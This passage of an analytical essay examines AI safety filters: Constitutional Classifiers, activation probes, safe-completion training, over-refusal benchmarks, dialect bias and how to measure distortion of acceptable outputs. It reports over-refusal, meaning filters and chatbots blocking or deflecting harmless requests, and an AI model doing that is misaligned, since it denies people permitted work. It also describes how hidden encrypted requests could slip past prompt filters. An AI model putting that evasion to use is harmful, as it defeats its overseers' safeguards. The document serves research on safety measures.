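| Odds of A over D | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

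Only drawing again gives the filtered distribution, though the fixed message also preserves the odds among A to D. With a second model, the probability of an acceptable reply y becomes

a(y) + (1 − A₁) × b(y),

where b is the second model's distribution. The odds stay the same only if the second model divides its probability among the acceptable replies in the same proportions as the first. This hardly matters when the classifier flags 5% of replies. When it flags 99%, the second model writes 99% of what users see, and the variety of the output depends almost entirely on that model.

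Drawing again after each rejected reply gives the classifier more chances to miss a bad one. On a prompt where 99% of replies are bad, redrawing with a classifier that misses one bad reply in a hundred returns a bad reply about half the time, as calculated earlier. If the system shows a fixed message instead of redrawing, the user sees a bad reply only about 1% of the time. The fixed message is therefore safer for requests that clearly seek harmful material, even though it doesn't produce the filtered distribution.

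Allowing one redraw is a reasonable compromise. It raises the chance of a bad reply on that prompt to only about 2%, and on a prompt where 5% of replies are bad, it cuts the share of users who get the fixed message from 5% to about 0.2%.

### Safety layers and built-in safety in 2020

Researchers compared the two designs before today's chatbots existed. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) used a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained on Reddit conversations and then on smaller sets of dialogues by crowdworkers. The chatbot had no safety training.

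Their "safety layer" was a classifier that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the system gave a stock answer or suggested a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. They tested it on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive replies. Human judges found 55% of the original chatbot's replies acceptable. A standard safety classifier raised this to 87.2%, and one also trained on about 5,000 similar conversations raised it to 94.4%. In ordinary conversation, crowdworkers found the chatbot about as engaging with the layer as without it.

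The alternative was to train the safe behaviour into the chatbot. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the training conversations, replaced the reply in each flagged example with a change of subject, and trained the chatbot on the result in the usual way. The finished chatbot needed no classifier. They wanted this partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier.

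The built-in version was much less offensive, but it also became evasive. On 2,000 Reddit conversations, an automatic check flagged 10.0% of the original chatbot's replies and 0.9% after fine-tuning on the modified data. The fine-tuned chatbot changed the subject in 66% of these conversations, and a version trained this way from scratch did so in 97%. When Xu and colleagues used a classifier to clean the Reddit training data, they removed only about 30% of the examples, which suggests that both versions changed the subject in many conversations that didn't call for it. On a set of politer conversations, both did so less than 1% of the time.

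### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover a much narrower danger, which is help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), has an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for replies, both fine-tuned language models.

The developers build the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests and replies for each category. The developers then vary these examples, such as by translating and paraphrasing them, and add harmless text to reduce false alarms.

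After each token the generator writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. A stop is final, so if the estimate wrongly spikes in the middle of a harmless reply, the user loses the rest of it. To discourage such spikes, training gradually switches from scoring the current estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far. The system doesn't generate another reply after a stop, so it belongs in the fixed-message column of the table.

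An early prototype of the classifier system, built to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% without them.

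The 0.38-point figure therefore applies to one kind of weapon. With a constitution that covered all four kinds, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. False alarms also increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### The cascade and the internal probe

The 2026 version costs far less to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with a cascade that judges each reply together with the conversation before it:

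1. A linear probe reads the generator's internal activations at every token and computes a score from a weighted sum of them.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

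A flag from the probe only sends the exchange to a second stage for checking, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious. In the test on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the generator has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. The complete cascade used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers.

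The probe, like any streaming check, is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful reply can begin with several harmless sentences. An ordinary loss would train the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight the loss mostly toward the places where the harm score is highest. This loss doesn't penalize the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless reply.

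From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They compare this with the 0.38% from the first paper, but their side-by-side results show a much smaller improvement, because the previous generation's refusal rate there is 0.073%. Two intermediate designs have slightly lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages over those two are that it needs less computation and resists misuse better.

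The 0.05% includes queries that the system was right to flag, so the rate of false alarms is no higher than that. But the rate in one field can be much higher than the average over all traffic. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry and biology and every flag fell on those, the system would flag 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

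### Broader filters and tests for over-refusal

A filter for harm in general has to judge far more borderline cases. Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Two common sets are XSTest (Röttger et al.) and OR-Bench (Cui et al.).

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used such tests to compare Llama Guard with their own method, AlignBeam. AlignBeam changes how a reply begins without changing the generator's weights. For the first few tokens, it mixes the generator's probabilities with those of a small model that has had refusal training. The generator then finishes three candidate replies on its own, and another small model picks the safest. The generator tested was Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. The AdvBench column is for harmful requests, and the other two are for harmless ones.

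| Share of replies counted as refusals | AdvBench | OR-Bench, hard set | JailbreakBench, benign set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 99.4% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard on replies | 99.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

Llama Guard appears to block more than a third of the harmless requests, according to a crude measure that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases. The list includes the single words "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", so a useful answer that mentions that something is illegal counts as a refusal. This may explain why a base model without safeguards seems to refuse a tenth of the harmless requests. The filter's effect is closer to the increase over that baseline, which is 24 points on OR-Bench and 29 on JailbreakBench.

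The paper also reports an "accuracy" of 0.1% and 0% for the reply filter on these two sets, and concludes that the filter blocks nearly every harmless request. That doesn't fit with refusal rates of 35% and 39%. The column more likely shows the share of replies that the judge labeled unsafe. The judge was also a Llama Guard model, so a Llama Guard filter would leave it almost nothing to flag. On this reading, the judge labeled 13.6% and 8.0% of the unfiltered replies unsafe, and some of the filter's extra refusals were correct, because a base model can give a bad answer to a harmless question.

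Refusal rates on XSTest need similar care, because a model should refuse some of the test's 450 prompts. AlignBeam raised the refusal rate on the whole set from 5.6% to 40.0%, but only part of that increase can be over-refusal.

None of these percentages is comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers. Over-refusal tests consist of borderline prompts, while most real prompts are far from borderline. Sharma and colleagues' thresholds reflect this difference. They let their classifiers add up to 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench but only 0.5 on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Also, Llama Guard covers many kinds of harm, while Constitutional Classifiers cover only weapons.

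### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A trained model learns to open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If the model starts to comply instead, it continues much as it would have without the training.

AlignBeam gives some support to this, because it can add refusals to a base model by changing only the opening. In a test on AdvBench with a stronger mixing weight, the refusal rate rose from 30.4% with almost no mixing to 92.7% when the two models shared the first three tokens, but only to 97.3% when they shared the first twenty. A mathematics model was an exception. After six shared tokens, it opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues used twenty tokens for that model. These experiments show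 that a few tokens are often enough to produce a refusal, but not that refusal training leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged.

The next table shows what would happen if refusal training changed only how a response opens. Before training, the model usually answers the example request harmfully, sometimes answers it safely and occasionally refuses. Training raises the probability that the response opens with a refusal to 95%, but doesn't change how the model continues once it has started to comply.

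| | Start | Refusal training on the opening | Filter that draws again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Safe answer | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The training makes harmful and safe answers rare by the same factor, so a harmful answer is still twice as likely as a safe one when the model complies. The filter separates the two because it classifies answers by their content. On a harmless prompt, this idealized training would do less damage. It might add some unnecessary refusals but would keep the relative odds of all other replies. Real training changes shared weights, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve those odds.

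The wording of the refusals used in training also affects a model's safety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained two base models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed refusal template to replies in many styles. The models trained on more varied replies reached higher safety rates. They then fine-tuned the models on other data. Starting from the same level of safety, the models trained on narrow templates lost it faster, even when the new data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

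Their explanation involves a force that pulls a model back from the behaviour it has just learned. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a fully safe model grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of its next tokens when it replies safely. The sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same word, but 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten opening words, which makes the pull ten times weaker. They can't measure the force directly in a large model, so they present the experiments only as consistent with the theory. They also measured only safety, so it is unclear whether the variety of harmless replies followed the same pattern.

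A separate classifier avoids this weakness because its decision doesn't depend on the generator's weights. A probe may not avoid it, since fine-tuning the generator can change the activations the probe reads.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has moved part of its refusal training from judging requests to judging replies. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training and used it for GPT-5. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with

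reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A clear violation of the safety policy scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can earn a good reward if it points the user to something useful.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe replies to dual-use prompts, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as many to the rest. On a separate sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained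 reply more helpful in 30%.

The automatic helpfulness scores exaggerate one of the gains. On malicious prompts, the average score for safe replies rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with some safety information a 2, so adding that information raises the score by a point almost by definition.

Safe-completion training can increase benign variety on dual-use prompts, because the model can give many different partial answers where a refusal-trained model would have refused with one stock sentence. But it also reduces variety among fully safe replies, because their reward depends only on helpfulness. If A to D are fully safe with helpfulness scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and E scores 0 for safety, multiplying safety by helpfulness gives exactly the graded rewards used earlier for preference optimization, so the training sharpens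 the distribution in the same way. Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness but not variety.

The product also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. A very helpful reply with a safety score of 0.5 has a product of 0.5, more than D's 0.4, although D is completely safe. A filter with a strict threshold would remove the very helpful reply and keep D.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) changes less. The model still refuses the same requests, but its refusals are steered towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

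### Whether a classifier lets the generator stay diverse

In principle, a developer could use a classifier to handle refusals and train the generator less. The published tests of Constitutional Classifiers don't show whether this works, because the guarded models had already had harmlessness training. Sharma and colleagues present the classifiers as extra layers of protection around such a model. OpenAI also uses both kinds of safeguard. It trained GPT-5 with safe completions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it also runs a fast topic filter, followed when needed by a classifier that needs more compute.

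Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the prompts that people had written to defeat an early version of their classifiers. A model trained only to be helpful gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and a model with harmlessness training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the second model reduced this to 2%, and adding both input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers reduced harmful answers to these prompts far more than harmlessness training did, which suggests that a model without that training might be nearly as safe behind them, but the experiment didn't test that combination. The prompts were also unusually hard, so the small gap between 16% and 14% doesn't mean that harmlessness training does little on ordinary harmful requests.

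Researchers have put classifiers on less restricted generators, but they haven't measured how varied the outputs are. Xu and colleagues' chatbot had no safety training and stayed engaging with a safety layer, but engagement is only an indirect sign of variety. Chawla and colleagues put Llama Guard on a base model and counted refusals.

One practical reason to keep both output classifiers and refusal training is that a classifier for weapons information does not catch fraud or harassment. Without refusal training, the generator would also need a broad filter, which the Llama Guard results suggest would block many more harmless replies. That filter would also have more harmful replies to block, because a generator that rarely refuses writes them more often.

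Dropping refusal training might not restore much variety. Even the helpful-only model in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had been trained to be helpful. If that training uses graded scores, it sharpens the distribution whether or not the developer also penalizes harmful replies. The model's jokes and stories would still vary less, and the developer would have to change the helpfulness training to widen their range.

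## Whether harmful outputs can be separated from acceptable edgy ones

The acceptable replies that a filter blocks by mistake tend to be edgy, meaning that they are close in wording or subject to something the developer wants to block. Examples include a murder scene in a crime novel, a joke about suicide and a chemistry lesson on toxic gases. Harmful and acceptable replies are separable if some rule flags nearly all the harmful ones and few of the acceptable ones.

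Even a very good classifier can fail to separate them, for three reasons:

- People disagree about which replies are harmful.
- The answer depends on who is asking and why, which the text doesn't show.
- A correct rule exists but takes too much computing to apply.

Real classifiers also make avoidable mistakes, often because of biased training labels.

### A count of 10,000 replies

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful and 200 are edgy but acceptable. A classifier flags 90 of the harmful replies, 99 of the edgy ones, and no others.

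| | Replies | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Edgy but acceptable | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| Plainly acceptable | 9,700 | 0 | 9,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 189 | 9,811 |

The classifier removes only 1% of acceptable replies (99 of 9,900), but these make up more than half of what it flags (99 of 189) and about half of the edgy replies (99 of 200). An edgy reply becomes about half as likely relative to a plain one, so the result differs from the filtered distribution.

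Overall measures barely reflect this loss. If the 10,000 replies are distinct and equally likely, the KL divergence among the acceptable ones is about 0.01 nats. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the average surprise per token by at most −(ln ε)/n for a text of n tokens. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046 nats. In the paper's example, a filter that targets any text mentioning female actors could make such texts a hundred times rarer with almost no effect on the usual measure of model quality. The loss becomes obvious only when someone counts the affected replies separately.

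### Disagreement about the label

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swearing but insulted no group, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

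Participants' beliefs correlated most strongly with their ratings of the prejudiced posts. People who endorsed more racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while people who thought hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Correlations of that size account for about a third of the variation in ratings. People with more traditional values rated the swearing, which included a complaint about mosquito bites, as more offensive, but the correlation was only 0.25. For African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Sap and colleagues call the associations strong, which is fair only for the prejudiced posts. Even for those posts, Black and white participants both gave high average ratings of offensiveness, 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

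A classifier trained on people's ratings can match some raters' judgments more closely than others'. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts and compared their ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

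Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured disagreement about chatbot replies in 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. After removing careless raters, they had judgements from 104 people on every conversation. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

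A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority view on 34% of the conversations. The expert alone considered 30% unsafe, and the crowd alone considered 4% unsafe. By the crowd's standard, a classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would wrongly flag 105 of the 350 conversations and miss 14 unsafe ones.

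Individual raters' careless answers can't explain much of this gap, because a majority vote of 104 people mostly cancels them out. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard. Disagreement is probably much rarer in ordinary traffic, since Aroyo and colleagues chose provocative conversations, about half of which already had an unsafe label.

A developer can write a policy that defines which outputs count as harmful and train the classifier to follow it. This gives the classifier a consistent target, but users who would allow more will still consider some of its correct decisions over-refusal.

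### Dialect and identity words

Biased labels can also lead a classifier to flag text that few people would object to if they understood it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of reducing toxic output to a version of GPT-2, then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

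Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The quality was consistently lower when the tweet was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used by all four methods. Many abusive comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as signs of abuse. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English also mislabel it as toxic. One of the methods, an output filter, drew ten replies and returned the one rated least toxic by the same classifier PPLM used. The filter was therefore still biased, even though it left the generator's weights unchanged.

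Welbl and colleagues found similar effects in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages with high Perspective API scores from its training data, and the strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. This filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although they had been almost equally good before. Among the ethnic groups compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. Dhingra uses the term "erasure" for when groups disappear from a model's output, and points out that making a model safer can worsen this erasure.

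As the model became less toxic, a larger share of the outputs the classifier flagged were false positives. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores. Of the strictest model's outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The count of 10,000 replies shows why. If training reduces the harmful replies from 100 to 10 and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it flags 9 harmful replies and 99 acceptable ones, so 92% of the replies it flags are false positives. A filter applied to a well-trained model's outputs can therefore remove mostly acceptable text even if the filter's error rates haven't risen.

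These models and classifiers are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current filters, but related problems have persisted. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation fails to capture communities' differing attitudes towards reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. Better labels could teach a classifier that "gay" is not an insult, but they can't give it one correct answer when a community disagrees about a word.

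Filters may also be poorly suited to settings where people routinely discuss painful subjects. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google on real therapy sessions to see how much the systems would flag. They conclude that the results are relevant to the limits that developers of therapy chatbots may face.

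### Television scripts and comedy

Fiction offers a useful test because published work has already found an audience. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write popular television shows by repeatedly giving it episode summaries from the Internet Movie Database and Wikipedia and asking for scripts. In one case, described in Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*, ChatGPT refused to write a script from a *Game of Thrones* summary and showed a red warning about its usage policies.

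They also ran 81 real scripts from the same shows through the moderation system. According to a Times News press report (2024), the system flagged about 69% of the real scripts and 18% of the GPT-written ones. Flags were related to a show's maturity rating and genres such as crime, fantasy and animation.

Many of these flags may accurately describe the scripts, since crime dramas do contain violence. The error is treating "contains violence" as if it meant "unacceptable". A more accurate violence detector would flag even more of these scripts, so accuracy alone can't solve the problem. The developer needs a category that distinguishes a depiction of violence from a threat or an instruction.

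The lower rate for generated scripts doesn't necessarily mean the filter did less damage to them. ChatGPT may have left out the violent scenes, in which case the variety was lost before filtering. Real scripts may also be longer, which gives a filter more chances to find something to flag. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) adds that some of the shows flagged in the earlier audit were rated PG, which makes those flags hard to defend, and that GPT-4 may have moderated itself during generation. If it did, a low flag rate could mean that the model had learned to write blander scripts.

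Comedians describe a similar loss in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), an evaluation of language models as tools for writing comedy. One participant said a model refused to write dark material because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal intent. Another thought the filter was unnecessary for professionals, since "a writer is going to moderate themselves." These are individual impressions, and a user can't tell whether the cause is a filter, refusal training or a bland model.

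### The same text for a student and an attacker

Suppose a student and an attacker both ask why mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous, and the model gives them the same explanation of the gas that forms. The explanation helps the student avoid an accident, but the attacker might use it to hurt someone. A classifier that reads only the reply has to block both or neither, however much data it is trained on, because the two texts are identical.

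The developer can only decide whether blocking is worth its cost. If a share s of the people who ask would misuse the reply, blocking it is worthwhile when

s × (harm from one misuse) > (1 − s) × (benefit of one honest use).

If one person in 10,000 would misuse a reply, removing it is justified only if the harm from that misuse is more than 9,999 times the benefit to each of the other people. Only the harm that the reply adds should count. An explanation of a bleach hazard adds very little, because the warning is already printed on the bottle. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent easily justify removal, because one misuse could kill many people and hardly any student needs them.

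The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers draws a line between school chemistry and the purification of controlled chemicals. A classifier can't tell from a reply who asked for it or why, so the rule depends on how much practical help the text gives. The rule still blocks the occasional chemist who has a legitimate need for the restricted details. Reading the whole conversation would help only if people were honest about their reasons, and an attacker can claim to be a student.

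Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty, because a sentence containing one can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own and so shouldn't use such words, though they accept that this rule would be wrong for some applications. Dialogue in a novel seems a clear exception, since the speaker is a character who does have an identity.

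### When the rule is too hard to compute

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that a filter can fail even when there is a definite fact about what is harmful. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts and has three premises:

1. The filter has much less computing time than the model. Otherwise the developer could use the filter in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter was safe.
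2. Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of calculations, even with many computers working in parallel.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the task is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Squaring ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses far more squarings and a number too large for anyone to factor, so only its creator can use the shortcut. No one has proven that there is no other shortcut. A quantum computer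 would break this version, but cryptographers have proposed others that might withstand one.

An attacker uses the solution to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. Software that samples text from a language model uses random bits to choose each token, so the attacker supplies this string instead and gets an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

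If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attack doesn't need a time-lock puzzle. It then defeats any polynomial-time filter, under the weaker assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

The theorem about output filters also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true standard of harm while running. Ball and colleagues construct a standard under which a text is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. They make the puzzle so long that even a filter with more computing time than the model can't tell these texts from safe ones. They suggest a more realistic example of harm that is hard to see, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

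The theorems prove that such models can exist, not that any deployed model decodes hidden requests. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone against a model that might be working with an attacker, but it is not evidence of how well filters handle ordinary requests.

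The prompt theorem also doesn't rule out other defences. In the construction, the model answers the decrypted request in plain text, so an output classifier could still catch the reply. A probe on the model's activations might detect the request once the model has decrypted it. The construction for outputs fits harms that emerge later better than dangerous instructions, because instructions that an ordinary reader can follow are not hidden behind a puzzle that nobody has time to solve.

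Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to be part of the model's own judgement. Their results only partly support this, since ruling out some external filters doesn't show that training judgement into a model would work. The theorems also don't address edgy replies. A crude joke is hard to classify because people disagree about whether it's acceptable or because that depends on the audience, and more computing power wouldn't help with either problem.

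### Differences between categories

Some kinds of harmful output may be much easier than others to separate from acceptable output. A policy on weapons can list substances and production steps, whereas the acceptability of insults, sexual content and violence in fiction depends more on taste and context. If so, we can infer little about a filter for nerve agents from the failures with television scripts.

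The available figures support this but don't prove it. The latest version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged about one query in 2,000, while the moderation system in the television audit flagged more than two thirds of real scripts. But most ordinary queries have nothing to do with weapons, and many television scripts contain violence. Even with a low overall rate, the classifiers could wrongly flag a large share of the few legitimate questions close to the boundary.

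The rater studies don't settle the question either. Sap and colleagues looked only at offensive language, and the DICES figures combine every kind of harm, so neither shows whether people agree more about technical dangers. Agreement also varies within a category. Black and white participants both rated the openly prejudiced posts as offensive on average, so a filter for insults can probably catch blatant cases without much controversy. Intent is hard to judge in technical subjects too, as the example of the student and the attacker shows. A weapons policy can handle this difficulty because few honest users need the most dangerous details.

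The harm from an output that a filter misses depends on its category. If the filter misses a crude joke in a comedian's draft, the comedian can delete it, so a developer could set a loose threshold for jokes and keep most of the edgy material. Instructions for a weapon endanger people outside the conversation, which justifies a strict threshold even if it blocks some legitimate chemistry. A single threshold for both would either block too much of the comedian's material or let through too many weapon instructions.

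## Testing whether acceptable outputs keep their distribution

A developer who adds a filter or retrains a model can count how many harmful replies disappeared. Checking that nothing else changed is harder, because the developer must show that the distribution of acceptable replies is nearly the same as before.

### Choosing the baseline

The developer collects replies from the system before and after the change, using the same prompts, temperature, length limit and standing instructions. The developer then discards the unacceptable replies from both sets and compares the rest. The share discarded from the new system measures how often it still fails, which is a separate result.

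Comparing the new system with the unfiltered original would count the intended removals as damage. The table reports this difference as total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the second row, half of the original replies are harmful, and A to D share the other half in their usual proportions. The last row shows a system that removes E but also swaps A's probability with D's and B's with C's.

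| Change | Distance from the unfiltered original | Distance from the filtered baseline, acceptable replies only | Effective number of acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter, 5% of replies harmful | 0.05 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Exact filter, 50% of replies harmful | 0.50 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Filter that also reverses the odds | 0.49 | 0.47 | 3.5 |

An exact filter on the half-harmful prompt looks nearly three times as damaging as the lower temperature when both are compared with the unfiltered original, even though the filter did not change the odds among acceptable replies. Diversity scores have the same problem. The five original replies are as varied as 4.0 equally likely ones, so removing E looks like a loss of variety unless the baseline also excludes E.

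The filter under test should not also judge which replies are acceptable. If it wrongly blocks an acceptable reply and also defines the baseline, that reply is missing from both the baseline and the filtered outputs, so the comparison shows no loss. The comparison should include unnecessary refusals as a kind of reply, since an increase in them is one of the changes the developer is trying to detect.

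On prompts where the old system almost never gives a bad reply, filtering barely changes the baseline, so the developer can skip that step. An output classifier doesn't change the generator, so the developer can test it simply by running it on a sample of acceptable replies and checking whether it blocks some kinds more often than others.

### KL divergence from token probabilities

With access to both models' token probabilities, a developer can estimate the KL divergence from the filtered baseline directly. Let a be the old model's distribution and q the new one's, with acceptance rates A₁ and A₂. After drawing replies from the old model and keeping the acceptable ones, the developer computes

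(average of ln[a(y)/q(y)] over those replies) − ln A₁ + ln A₂.

The last two terms remove the effect of the bad replies from each distribution. In the five-reply example, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.053 + 0.051 − 0.009 = 0.095 nats, while an exact filter gives zero.

Most reports instead give an average KL per token, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position of a fixed text. This can reveal changes too small to show up in a few hundred samples, but the number is hard to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average KL of 0.01 nats per token, however, corresponded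 to a change in roughly 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens, depending on the model and the text.

The conversion varies because a few tokens can account for most of the average KL. Felicio found that when two compression methods were tested on different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had changed more top tokens in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower total variation had done so in 1%. These were mostly compressed models, not safety-trained ones, but this problem with averaging doesn't depend on why the probabilities changed. Reporting total variation alongside KL takes almost no extra work.

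### Benign-prompt results for steering and refusal removal

Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes, for example to make it refuse more often. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the per-token KL divergence between steered and unsteered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on benign and harmful prompts. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and then quickly levelled off.

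An average over a long reply would dilute such a spike. If three tokens each diverge by 1 nat and the next 197 don't diverge at all, the average is only 0.015 nats per token. Low values later in the reply don't prove that the later text would stay the same, because both models score the same fixed reply. A steered model that opened differently would also continue differently.

Measuring only the first token is no better. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that models edited to remove refusals could lose abilities even when their first-token divergence was small.

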